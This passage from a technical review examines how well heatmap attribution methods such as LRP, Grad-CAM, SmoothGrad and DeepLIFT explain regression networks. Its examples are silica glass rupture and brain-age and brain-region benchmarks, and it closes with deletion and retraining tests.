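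The missing negative gradients matter here because connectivity falls with age in all the regions the maps highlight, so strong connectivity should lower the predicted age. A feature that responds to strong connectivity would have a negative gradient, and LayerCAM would drop it, although a feature that responds to weak connectivity could still appear. The map for a 40-year-old with strong connections may omit the main reason for the low estimate.

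Sun and colleagues compared their average heatmap with a linear regression of connectivity on age. Both marked part of the parahippocampal cortex, but the heatmap also marked the precuneus and several other regions. They took the extra regions as evidence that the network captures nonlinear effects of ageing, and curved regressions did fit those regions better than straight lines. But an inaccurate heatmap would also differ from the regression, and they had no known correct answer to show which explanation was right.

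### Predicting when a sheet of glass breaks

Font-Clos and colleagues did have something to compare with. They studied sheets of silica two layers thick, in which silicon and oxygen atoms form a network of rings. In a perfect crystal every ring is a hexagon, while a glass also contains larger and smaller rings. They measured disorder by the variance in ring size, and simulated about 1,000 sheets with a disorder of 0.2, another 1,000 with 0.3, and 1,000 with values between 0.25 and 1. Each sheet has 3,456 atoms and is about 85 Å (8.5 nanometres) wide.

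The simulation stretched each sheet in steps of 0.005% of its original width and let the atoms settle after every step. The rupture strain is the strain at which the first bond broke. The network received only a 128 × 128 pixel image of the sheet before stretching, with the silicon atoms shown as blurred dots on a noisy background.

The researchers trained versions of ResNet50 to predict the disorder, the rupture strain, the position of the first broken bond, and the path of the final crack. Because the sheets repeat at their edges, the researchers could shift and flip each picture to make 64 equally valid copies. The 41,792 training images for a disorder of 0.2 therefore come from only 653 sheets, and the test images come from another 181.

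For those test sheets, a straight-line fit between predicted and true rupture strain gave an R² of 0.79. For the set with varied disorder, Font-Clos and colleagues report an R² of 0.80 in the most ordered third of the range, 0.68 in the middle third and 0.52 in the most disordered third.

They had also tried a simpler method that classified each atom by its surroundings. It identified 99.4% of the atoms involved in the first break but wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. This gave around 140 false positives per sheet and about three correct detections, so they turned to a network that takes the whole sheet as input.

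### Where the maps pointed

To make a heatmap, the researchers computed the weighted sum of feature maps for each of the 64 copies of a sheet, took absolute values, and averaged the results. Averaging over shifted copies should reduce effects that depend on where an atom falls relative to the image's border. But taking absolute values before averaging prevents scores that change sign between copies from cancelling, so noise can look like a steady signal.

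They made maps from four depths of the network and compared them with known properties of the sheets:

| Predicted quantity | Size of map | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 32 × 32 | Rings that are not hexagons | Positive correlation |
| Disorder | 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 | Rings that are not hexagons | Negative correlation |
| Disorder | 4 × 4 | Rings that are not hexagons | Positive correlation |
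| Rupture strain | 4 × 4 | Site of the first broken bond | Close in sheets that break early, further off in sheets that break late |
| Rupture strain | 32 × 32 | Potential energy of each atom | Positive correlation, strongest in sheets that break early |

The researchers illustrate the disorder result with the 32 × 32 maps, which match the defects best. At the two middle depths, the same network's maps highlight the ordinary hexagons more than the defects. The absolute value may explain this, because a middle layer could contain features that respond to hexagons and lower the predicted disorder. Without their minus sign, these features would look like evidence of disorder. A signed map could have tested this. Someone who had looked only at the 16 × 16 maps might have concluded that the network ignores defects.

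The rupture result is more impressive, because this network received no information about where the sheets broke. The distance from the brightest point of each map to the first broken bond was small for sheets that broke at a low strain and grew with the rupture strain. The maps also became more diffuse as the predicted strain rose.

For the networks that predict position, the researchers combined the maps for the horizontal and vertical coordinates into arrows, and found that the arrows point towards the break. The published formula takes absolute values, which would make every arrow point into the same quadrant, so some further step must have restored the signs.

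The disorder network was also applied to microscope images of real silica. Its predictions agreed well with direct measurements, and the maps again highlighted defects. Nobody had stretched those samples, so there was no break to compare the maps with.

### What the match with the break shows

If a map highlights the break, that is some evidence that the network relies on that part of the sheet and that the map reflects this. A point chosen at random would lie about 33 Å from the break on average, but a map could easily do better than that, because breaks tend to start at unusual structures, which heatmaps often highlight anyway. A harder test would be whether the map comes closer to the break than the atom with the highest potential energy, which can be found without a network.

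The misses in strong sheets are harder to interpret. The weakest place in a sheet sets its rupture strain. If one place fails at a strain of 0.12 and everything else holds until 0.18, an accurate network has to use that place. If twenty places would fail between 0.18 and 0.19, the network can predict the strain well without identifying which one fails first, and a diffuse map would be correct. Font-Clos and colleagues similarly suggest that the network uses patterns across the whole image in these cases. But a bright area far from the break could also be a patch that raised the predicted strain, and taking the absolute value removes the sign that would show this.

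Another experiment in the study used no heatmaps. The researchers took sheets four times as long as those in training, slid a window along each one, and had the network predict the rupture strain at every position. The quarter of the sheet with the lowest predictions contained the break almost 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a random quarter. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap that the network can identify weak regions, because it depends only on the network's predictions. It doesn't show which atoms within a window affected the prediction. A researcher could test this by rearranging the bonds in a bright area into hexagons, then running both the network and the simulation again. The predicted strain should change if the map is right, and the simulated rupture strain should change with it if the network is also right.

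### One cell covers many pixels

The 4 × 4 maps divide each sheet into 16 cells, and each cell covers 1,024 pixels and about 216 atoms. The receptive fields are larger still. They follow from the standard kernel sizes and strides of ResNet50:

| Size of map | Width of one cell | Width of its receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2.7 Å | 23 Å |
| 16 × 16 | 5.3 Å | 66 Å |
| 8 × 8 | 10.6 Å | whole sheet |
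| 4 × 4 | 21 Å | whole sheet |

A bright cell in a 4 × 4 map therefore shows where a feature responded, but the atoms that caused the response could in principle lie anywhere in the sheet. The position is still informative because nearby atoms usually have the most influence, though the calculation doesn't guarantee that they do.

Shallower layers give finer maps, but their features describe only small patches, and the rest of the network may combine those patches in ways that a single weight per feature map can't express. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, on photographs, maps from shallower layers located objects progressively less well. Their deep maps had trouble with bicycles, and they thought a 14 × 14 grid was too coarse to capture such thin objects.

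In the hippocampus study, a cell in the last convolution layer is 16 voxels wide, or about 3.2 cm, and its receptive field is at least 98 voxels wide, which is longer than a brain. Grad-CAM on that layer could hardly separate neighbouring brain regions. LayerCAM looks sharper because it adds maps from the shallow layers, so its fine detail comes from features that respond to small local patterns. The features that combine information from across the brain still contribute only broad patches.

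## Brain scans with a known signal region

The ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities inside the brain, enlarge with age and in multiple sclerosis. A network that estimates age from brain scans could therefore mistake the disease for ageing. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this error in heatmaps and got opposite results from the same network.

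The network was a 3D ResNet-50, a convolutional network for volumetric images, trained to predict age. The heatmaps covered 142 patients and healthy people matched to them by age, sex, education, income and genetic background. LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass) assigned more importance to the area around the ventricles in patients than in healthy people. SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and Input×Gradient assigned it less. The first result suggests that the network mistakes the disease for ageing, and the second that it has learned to correct for the disease. A second network, trained from a different random start, gave the same conflicting results.

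Siegel and colleagues conclude that the two explanations can't both be true. This is slightly too strong, because they divided each person's scores by the 99th percentile of that person's map. Suppose a ventricle scores 2 in both a patient and a healthy person, but the 99th percentiles are 8 and 4. The scaled scores are then 0.25 and 0.5, so the ventricle seems to matter less in the patient even though its original score is the same. This could account for part of the disagreement, but we can't tell which to believe by looking at the maps.

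### Targets that depend on one region

To find out which methods to trust, Siegel and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers from about 45,000 brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Earlier tests had added artificial lesions to scans, but a network trained on such scans may learn to spot the artificial pattern. The researchers left the scans unaltered and changed the number the network had to predict.

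The UK Biobank supplies measurements of each brain, such as the volume of the left hippocampus. These make poor targets by themselves, because many brain measurements vary together with head size, age and the scanner. A network could estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles, which are easier to see. If a heatmap then marked the ventricles, nobody could tell whether the heatmap was wrong or the network had actually used them.

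The researchers therefore removed whatever a measurement shares with the rest of the brain. For the hippocampus, they started from 99 measurements of deep brain structures and left out those of either hippocampus. They computed the principal components of the others, which are weighted sums that capture the variation the measurements have in common. They then fitted the hippocampal volume $v$ as a linear function of the first $K$ components $c_k$ and used the remainder as the target:

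$$t = v - \Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k c_k\Big).$$

They chose $K$ by eye, from maps of where the target correlated with scan brightness. Deep structures needed 15 to 75 components. Targets in the cortex, which they corrected with a set of 444 measurements, needed 100 to 425.

As a check, they set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the erased scans. The table gives the R² for six of the ten targets, along with the share of significantly correlated voxels that lay inside the target region:

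| Target | R², full scans | R², region erased | Correlated voxels inside, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.74 | 0.00 | 15% | 100% |
| Caudate, volume | 0.88 | 0.03 | 14% | 99% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.72 | 0.04 | 11% | 90% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.27 | 0.00 | 7% | 52% |
| Lateral ventricle, volume | 0.71 | 0.00 | 42% | 97% |
| Brain stem, volume | 0.77 | 0.31 | 10% | 45% |

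For most targets, a network without the region can predict almost nothing. The brain stem is an exception, and the correction also worked less well for cortical thickness. About half the voxels that correlate with the insular target still lie outside the insula. Those correlations are probably weak, since even a tiny correlation is statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 scans.

The researchers also erased a margin around each region, but they give its width as 20 mm in one part of the paper and 2 mm in another. The difference matters because a 20 mm margin around the hippocampus would include a good deal of other tissue.

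### Diseases, lesions and age

Real diseases often affect several regions at once, so Siegel and colleagues also invented two "artificial diseases". In the first, a person counts as a patient if the gyrus rectus, a fold of the frontal lobe, has an area above the 60th percentile and the caudate has a volume at or below the 40th. The second combines a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The researchers left out everyone between the two percentiles on either measurement. Their networks classified 83% and 80% of people correctly, only modestly better than the roughly 75% a network would get by labeling everyone healthy.

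Another target was lesion load, the volume of bright spots in the white matter that doctors associate with stroke and dementia. The network predicted it with an R² of 0.93, and each person's lesion map served as the known region. The researchers didn't correct this target, so the network could also have used other signs of ageing. But it is very unlikely to have reached that accuracy without using the lesions.

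Brain age has no known signal region, so the researchers ranked 101 brain regions by their scores and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions that earlier research had linked to ageing. A random ranking would match about three. The researchers acknowledge that this tests only whether a map is plausible.

### How the methods scored

The researchers took the absolute value of every score, smoothed the maps slightly, and kept only the top 1% of voxels. They then used three measures:

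- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls inside the known region.
- The true positive rate is the share of maps in which the target is among the three highest-scoring brain regions.
- The false positive rate is the share of maps with a strong score more than 2 cm from the target. A score counts as strong if it exceeds the 99th percentile of the scores within those 2 cm.

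On relevance mass accuracy, SmoothGrad beat every version of LRP and Grad-CAM, with p-values below 0.00001. The other two measures show how the losing methods failed. The table gives the range over four LRP rule sets and the result for Grad-CAM on the last convolution layer:

| Target | False positives, LRP | False positives, SmoothGrad | True positives, Grad-CAM | True positives, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
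| Pallidum, brightness | 11–45% | 1% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, brightness | 26–48% | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 29–59% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 41–72% | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 86–99% | 4% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 63–86% | 22% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 23–35% | 5% | 68% | 99% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 8–22% | 2% | 61% | 99% |

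LRP and Grad-CAM are the two methods that brain researchers use most, according to the two reviews that Siegel and colleagues consulted. LRP often marked distant regions, frequently on both sides of the brain, which a doctor could mistake for a real, widespread effect. Grad-CAM often missed the target, and finer maps from earlier layers didn't fix this. Using the second-to-last layer group raised the true positive rate from 6% to 65% for the hippocampus but lowered it from 84% to 8% for the caudate.

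Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT also did well. The three methods that passed the test are therefore the ones that gave the ventricles less weight in multiple sclerosis, which favours the view that the network adjusts for the disease. This evidence is indirect because the benchmark only tests whether a method finds the right place in a map, while the comparison of patients with healthy people also depends on the strength of the scores.

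Siegel and colleagues repeated the main analysis with a second architecture, DenseNet-121, and found the same pattern. Several of them work in Tübingen, and a University of Tübingen project, *Validating Explainable AI in Clinical Neuroimaging*, will extend this kind of test to more architectures and disease patterns by the end of 2028. Results from an unrelated team would be more reassuring, because the targets, the correction and the scoring all come from one group.

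### Why LRP marked the wrong places

In a ReLU network, Input×Gradient is the most basic form of LRP, so its success suggests that the more elaborate rules are at fault. The researchers tested four rule sets. All four use the ε-rule in the last layer and either the α2β1-rule or the z⁺-rule (also called the α1β0-rule) in most other layers.

On the artificial oceans, the z⁺-rule lost the signs of the contributions. It can also put scores in the wrong place, as a small example shows. Let $t$ be a voxel in the target region and $v$ a voxel with an extreme value at the edge of a ventricle, and let three neurons compute

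$$h_1 = t + v,\qquad h_2 = v,\qquad g = h_1 - h_2.$$

The ventricle's contribution cancels, so $g$ always equals $t$. With $t = 1$ and $v = 4$, Input×Gradient correctly gives the target a score of 1 and the ventricle a score of 0. The z⁺-rule ignores the negative path through $h_2$, passes all the relevance to $h_1$, and splits it 1 to 4, so the target gets 0.2 and the ventricle gets 0.8, although the ventricle has no effect on the output.

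Siegel and colleagues suspect something of this kind and list three possible causes: the rules favour high-contrast edges, they discount negative effects, and extreme brightness values inflate the scores. In their results, LRP did best on large structures with sharp outlines, such as the lateral ventricles.

Two of the four rule sets in their table of false positives use the flat rule, which ignores voxel brightness, in the first layer. This lowered the false positive rate in all 16 comparisons. For the caudate, the rate fell from 53% to 29% in one comparison and from 59% to 38% in another. This suggests that extreme brightness is part of the problem, but it can't be the whole problem, since the rates for the insula stayed above 85%.

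Taking absolute values may also have hurt LRP. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) applied a rule with the same weights, 2 for positive and −1 for negative contributions, to a photograph classifier. The positive and negative scores largely cancelled, but their magnitudes added up to 21 times the output in the median case. If the same happens in brain networks, taking absolute values makes scores that would have cancelled look like evidence.

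Siegel and colleagues discussed their implementation with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of LRP's developers, and don't consider the method itself flawed. They advise treating the standard rule sets as provisional until someone designs and tests rules for brain scans.

They attribute Grad-CAM's result to its maps being too coarse for small structures and to brain scans containing few objects of the kind that deep layers represent. A simpler cause may also contribute. Standard Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so the target region can disappear from a person's map if it lowers the prediction for that person.

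### The reversed ranking on photographs

Siegel and colleagues then ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs in which people had outlined the main object. The ranking nearly reversed. LRP and Grad-CAM placed a large share of their scores inside the object, and SmoothGrad did worse. The researchers attribute this to a domain mismatch, meaning that developers tuned LRP and Grad-CAM to photographs, which have sharp edges and distinct objects.

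However, the photограph and brain-scan experiments also differ in the type of network and in how the scores were processed. The photograph network is a classifier, while most of the brain networks are regressors. For photographs, the researchers summed the scores across colour channels and discarded negative totals, whereas for brain scans they took the absolute value of every score. The artificial-disease tasks partly separate these factors because they involve classifying brain scans, and SmoothGrad did well on them too.

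The outlines are also a weaker standard than the corrected brain regions. Nobody has shown that the network uses only the object, and a classifier may recognise a boat partly by the water. A method can also find the object without explaining the classification. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, every LRP rule except the most basic one ranked the pixels of a photograph almost identically for two different classes. Such a map covers the object for either class, so it scores well against an outline but shows little about why the network preferred one class.

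### Pixels that cancel noise

The brain benchmark has a difficulty of its own, which two pixels are enough to show. Pixel A contains a signal of 3 plus an offset of 2, perhaps from the scanner, so its value is 5. Pixel B contains only the offset, so its value is 2. To predict the signal, the best model is

$$f = A - B = 5 - 2 = 3.$$

Pixel B is a suppressor. By itself it is unrelated to the signal, but the model needs it to remove the offset from A.

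In 2014, Haufe and colleagues described this problem for linear models of brain data. *Explainable AI in Neuro-Imaging*, a 2020 talk abstract from the US National Institute of Mental Health, also notes that a voxel with little information of its own can get a strong weight if the model uses it to cancel noise. Siegel and colleagues cite *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data With Suppressor Variables* (Wilming and colleagues, 2022), which includes such noise-cancelling variables, called suppressors, in a test with known answers.

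A faithful map of this model must give B a nonzero score. The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, and Input×Gradient gives 5 and −2. If the benchmark's mask covers only A, the gradient map gets a relevance mass accuracy of 50% and the Input×Gradient map gets 71%. Both maps correctly show that the model uses B, but the benchmark would score them below a map that left B out, which would get 100%.

The correction procedure creates this situation. The corrected hippocampal target is the hippocampal volume minus a weighted sum of components measured elsewhere in the brain. To predict it, a network must estimate not only the hippocampal volume but also those components, for example from the size of the head. The rest of the brain then has the same role as pixel B.

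Erasing the target region can't detect this. Suppose that the signal and the offset vary independently from person to person and by equal amounts. The best possible R² depends on what the network sees:

| Visible pixels | Best R² |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 |
| B only (target region erased) | 0 |
| A only (surroundings erased) | 0.5 |

Without A, the network has only the offset, which is unrelated to the signal. The erasing experiment would therefore be expected to give an R² of zero even if the full network relied heavily on other regions. The result shows that the target region is necessary, but it doesn't rule out that the network also uses the rest of the image. To test for that, the researchers could erase everything except the target region and see whether accuracy fell, or change the surroundings in the input to an already trained network. In the example, setting B to zero raises the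 output from 3 to 5, which shows that the output depends on B.

Siegel and colleagues know about the problem but treat it inconsistently. They state in the main text that any score outside the target region is a confident sign that the method has failed. In the supplement, however, they concede that predicting a corrected target requires information from elsewhere, and that scores outside the region could reflect suppressors. They dismiss these as "a rather technical insight of model behavior" and argue that medical heatmaps should favour regions with a direct link to the target.

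A doctor may well prefer such maps. But under that standard the mask marks where the signal lies rather than what the network uses, so a map can score high without being faithful. A researcher checking whether a network depends on the scanner's offset would need to see pixel B.

Suppressors probably don't explain LRP's false positives. In the two-pixel model, the z⁺-rule attributes the whole output to pixel A and none to pixel B, the suppressor, so it tends to leave suppressors out of the heatmap. The false positives seem more likely to come from high contrast.

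They do make SmoothGrad's success harder to interpret. If the network estimates the offset from a thousand voxels equally, its sensitivity to each is only −0.001, compared with 1 for pixel A. Keeping only the top 1% of voxels could then remove nearly all of those thousand from the map. SmoothGrad's low false positive rates therefore rule out a strong, concentrated dependence on other regions, but not a weak one spread over the whole brain.

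### Earlier evidence for LRP

Researchers had reason to trust LRP on brain scans before this benchmark. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020) describes a comparison of four methods on networks that detect Alzheimer's disease, in which LRP did best overall. The criterion was whether identically trained networks produced similar maps. A method that traces the outlines of the ventricles would pass easily, because the outlines are the same for every network.

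Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues ran a more relevant check in *Towards the interpretability of deep learning models for multi-modal neuroimaging* (2022). They used groups of convolutional networks to estimate age, with data from a study of 2,637 people aged 18 to 82. Taylor, Shock and colleagues report that they first tried LRP on a simulation of brain ageing, where high scores marked evidence for a greater age and low scores for a lower one. On real scans, the strongest scores lay in and around the ventricles.

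The simulation and the UK Biobank test don't contradict each other. The simulation tested whether the scores had the right direction, and a map's scores can have the right direction in the correct region while the map also marks other regions by mistake. Siegel and colleagues object that artificial patterns may not represent real anatomy, which is a fair reason to give their own test more weight when judging location.

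Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025) returned to these networks in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*. During training, they had fixed the output bias at the sample's average age, which built the reference into the network. The layers below therefore had to learn how much older or younger than average each person was, and a negative score counts as evidence for a younger-than-average brain.

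They compared LRP scores with known markers of ageing in 1,855 people. The strongest correlation was 0.69, with the volume of the ventricles. This is weaker support for the maps than it seems, because a useless map could produce a similar result. LRP scores add up to the prediction, so after the average age is subtracted, the total is larger for older people, who also have larger ventricles. A map that gave every region the same fixed share of the total would therefore correlate with ventricular volume. Comparing people of the same predicted age would be a better test.

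Zero-valued voxels were also a problem in this study, because LRP gives them no score. The researchers expected the fluid-filled spaces around small blood vessels to raise the predicted age, but these spaces have a brightness close to zero on one type of scan. They therefore widened the regions by one or two voxels to capture scores at the borders, but still found no consistent sign that the networks used these spaces.

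The cerebellum mattered more than expected. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* lists this as an incorrect attribution, but the network may really use the cerebellum.

### The ventricles or their surroundings

Taylor, Shock and colleagues compared LRP with DeepLIFT, using a network they trained on 524 people to predict age. Its average error was 6.55 years. LRP marked the ventricles, while DeepLIFT mostly marked the tissue just around them and gave more weight to structures such as the parahippocampal gyrus, which is involved in memory.

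DeepLIFT's map explains a difference in age better than LRP's, although an expert could accept either, since ventricles expand as the surrounding tissue shrinks. The middle of a ventricle contains fluid at any age, so it looks much the same in every scan. The voxels at the border change, because they hold tissue in a young brain and fluid in an old one. Contributions measured against an average brain should therefore lie mainly at the border, where DeepLIFT put them. The UK Biobank results also support this reading, as they suggest that LRP highlights the ventricles because of their contrast.

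The choice of reference doesn't seem to explain the difference. DeepLIFT gave almost the same regional pattern with a reference of zeros as with an average of the test scans. The pattern was also present in DeepLIFT's multipliers before they were multiplied by the change in brightness.

The two methods agreed on some changes with age. Both gave the transverse temporal gyrus, which processes sound, more weight in older people and the right fourth ventricle less. The right lateral ventricle and the caudate kept a fairly steady share. Agreement between two methods is better evidence than agreement between several studies that all use LRP. *Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models*, for example, cites the ventricles as a consistent finding of earlier research and then applies LRP again. If LRP favours high-contrast structures, such studies will keep finding the ventricles whether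 or not the networks depend on them.

Other methods do highlight the ventricles. Taylor, Shock and colleagues mention that Levakov and colleagues found this with SmoothGrad, which also highlighted the fluid-filled spaces around the brain. In *Voxel-level Importance Maps for Interpretable Brain Age Estimation*, Bintsi, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) used a second network instead of gradients or LRP. They trained it to add as much noise as possible to each voxel without spoiling the age estimate, assuming that important voxels tolerate little noise. In 13,750 UK Biobank scans, the voxels that tolerated the least noise were around the hippocampus, the brain stem and the ventricles.

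The cerebral cortex hardly appeared in their map. They suggest two reasons unrelated to the method. Their volunteers were aged 44 to 73, and the cortex changes most noticeably after 65. They had also warped every brain to a standard shape, which may have removed subtle differences in the cortex. Noise tolerance, like occlusion, can miss regions that carry the same evidence as each other.

In *Reframing the Brain Age Prediction Problem*, Gianchandani, Dibaji and colleagues (2023) propose predicting an age for every voxel instead of using heatmaps. They found Grad-CAM maps of a brain-age network coarse and hard to compare between people, and SmoothGrad maps more detailed. The network they trained to predict voxel ages had an average error of 5.96 years, compared with 6.56 for the network that returns one age.

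A map of voxel ages has a clear unit, years, but it doesn't explain the original network. The correct age of a single voxel is unknown, so during training the researchers gave every voxel the person's actual age, plus or minus up to two years of random noise. A network that learned this perfectly would give every voxel of a 60-year-old brain an age of about 60. The differences between regions therefore come from the network's errors, which may reflect real differences in ageing or how hard it is to estimate age from each region.

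### Finding the place and measuring the amount

SmoothGrad did best on the brain scans, but on the artificial oceans its maps had almost no correlation with the truth. The two benchmarks asked for different things:

| | Artificial oceans | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | Contribution of every cell | Region that holds the signal |
| Inputs that matter | All of them | One or more small regions |
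| Signs of the scores | Kept | Removed |
| Measure of success | Correlation with the contributions | Scores inside the region |

Suppose a network predicts the volume of the caudate from the brightness of the voxels along its edge. If the network is nearly linear, its sensitivity to those voxels is the same for a person with a large caudate as for a person with a small one, so SmoothGrad marks the same rim in both scans. Both maps would get a perfect score on the brain benchmark. But they would fail a test of contributions, because they don't show that the large caudate raised the prediction and the small one lowered it.

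Neither benchmark could have produced the other's findings. Every cell in the artificial oceans affects the output, so they can't be used to test whether a method marks irrelevant locations. The brain scans can't be used to test whether a method gets the size or sign of each contribution right, because nobody knows how much each voxel adds to the prediction and the researchers remove the signs from the heatmaps before scoring.

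The LRP results are also easier to reconcile when the rules are considered separately. The most basic rule did well on both the oceans and the brain scans. The composite rules, which treat positive and negative contributions differently, did best on the benchmark with circles and squares but failed on the brain scans. In the images of shapes, every background pixel was exactly zero, and most LRP rules can't give a score to a zero, so a rule that favours bright, sharp structures had almost nothing to mark except the shapes. In a brain scan, the caudate lies right beside a ventricle, which such a rule could mark instead.

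SmoothGrad is the best-supported method for questions about location, such as which region a brain-age network responds to. Its scores are in years per unit of brightness, so they can't show that a person's ventricles added four years to the estimate. Input×Gradient and DeepLIFT give scores in years, and they also found the right regions.

Siegel and colleagues nevertheless recommend SmoothGrad over both, mainly because it needs no reference. They object to Input×Gradient because its reference is zero, which they take to mean the empty space around the brain. But when preparing the scans, they subtracted about 233 from every brightness value and divided by about 414, so an input of zero stands for a brightness of 233, and empty space has a value of −0.56.

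For DeepLIFT, they used the average of 10,000 scans as the reference, though they consider such averages arbitrary. Still, using an average scan amounts to asking why this brain looks older than the average one, which a doctor might want to know. SmoothGrad needs no reference, but only because it doesn't divide the predicted age among the voxels.

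## Tests for maps when the true answer is unknown

Most researchers who train a regressor have neither a benchmark with known contributions nor a physical adjoint to compare its heatmaps with. They can still alter the image, randomize the network's weights or repeat the whole calculation, and see whether the map behaves as a faithful one would.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test checks whether the pixels with the highest scores control the output. A program replaces the top-ranked 10% of pixels with a reference value, runs the network again, and carries on with larger shares of the image. An insertion test starts from the reference image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. For a classifier, Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define the deletion score as an average over several fractions $q$,

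$$V_{\text{Del}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\phi(x_{-q}),$$

where $\phi$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_{-q}$ is the image without the top fraction $q$ of its pixels. A good map has a low deletion score, because the probability should collapse as soon as the important pixels go, and a high insertion score.

A regressor has no probability that could collapse. A predicted age can move either way when pixels disappear, so the test has to follow the signed change in the output. If a map of contributions is faithful, deleting a set of pixels $S$ should lower the output by roughly the sum of their scores:

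$$f(x) - f(x_{-S}) \approx \sum_{i \in S} R_i.$$

The average gap between the two sides, over many sets, has the unit of the output.

Suppose that a brain-age network returns 60 for the reference scan. For one person, region A adds 6 years, region B subtracts 5 and region C adds 1, so the prediction is 62. The person is actually 57. Deleting the regions in order of magnitude gives:

| Deleted regions | Output | Fall in output | Sum of deleted scores | Error |
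|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A | 56 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| A and B | 61 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 60 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Removing both A and B leaves the output only one year from its original value. Someone who looked only at the size of this change would conclude that the two most influential regions barely matter. The signed scores predict the change exactly at every step.

Deleting region A cuts the error from 5 years to 1, although the network relied on A more than on any other region. The error curve is worth plotting because it shows whether a region makes the prediction more accurate, but only the signed change in the prediction tests the map.

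If a map passes, its scores predicted the network's response to the deletions tested, relative to the reference used. If it fails, the map may be wrong, but the pixels may also act jointly, so that deleting a group has a different effect from the sum of their scores. No map can match every possible group of deletions unless the network is nearly linear. Comparing the gap between a map's predictions and the network's response with the gap for a rival method, or for a shuffled copy of the same map, is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero. Gradient maps need a test that makes small changes to the pixels instead of deleting them.

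Deletion and insertion can also favour opposite methods. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods on ImageNet photographs. With a ResNet-50 classifier, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.630, and the worst deletion score, 0.165. Guided IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients, had the best deletion score, 0.038, but came seventh on insertion. Grad-CAM's broad patches probably restore recognisable pieces of an object. When scores are fine and scattered, deleting the highest-scoring pixels leaves small holes across the object, which may confuse the classifier whether or not those pixels mattered.

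On breast scans, the same study got the reverse of the expected result. The average probability was 0.915 when a program deleted the pixels with the highest gradients first, but only 0.855 when it restored them first. One likely reason is that the classifier assigns a blank scan to the same class as most real ones. A regressor can have the same problem if its output for the reference image is close to its prediction for the original image, so anyone who runs these tests should report the output for the reference image.

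### Images unlike the training data

The main weakness of both tests is that half-erased images are unlike anything in the training data. The output may change because the erased pixels mattered, or because the network was never trained on images with holes. This can be worse in regression than in classification, because a probability stays between 0 and 1, whereas a network that predicts age from brain scans might return 140 years for a partly erased scan.

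Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was evidently still there, and the first network failed mainly because the damaged images were unlike its training data.

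Remove and retrain (ROAR) tests an attribution method by erasing its top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, training new networks from scratch, and measuring their accuracy. A steeper fall in accuracy means the method ranked the pixels better. The full study trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. For a regressor, the test would use the new networks' average error instead of accuracy.

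The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did no better than random. Two SmoothGrad variants that discard the sign did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradient maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

Part of the poor result comes from how the pixels are ranked. A signed ranking puts pixels with strongly negative gradients at the bottom, even though the output depends heavily on them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, all three did slightly better than random. Rankings for this test should use magnitudes for regression networks too.

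### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues justify retraining with artificial data in which a linear model predicts whether a signal $z$ is positive. The 16 inputs are

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10},$$

where $\eta$ is a disturbance shared by all the inputs, $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is independent noise, and $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero for only four inputs. They deleted the other twelve first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, the accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held until all twelve had gone. They read the early fall as a false alarm.

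It wasn't entirely false, because the original model does depend on those twelve inputs. They are suppressors: the best linear model generally gives them nonzero weights to cancel the disturbance in the other four. A model retrained on only those four can cancel most of the disturbance by combining them. Retraining therefore measures how much information is left in the data, and can miss what the original network used.

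The distinction matters for scientific images. Suppose a map correctly marks the ocean cells that a network uses, but their neighbours carry nearly the same temperatures. When the marked cells are removed, a retrained network will use the neighbours instead and predict almost as well, so the map fails the test even though it is faithful. A pass is more informative because it means that the marked pixels held information that the retrained networks couldn't recover from the rest of the image. But a pass is evidence about the original network only if that network used the information too.

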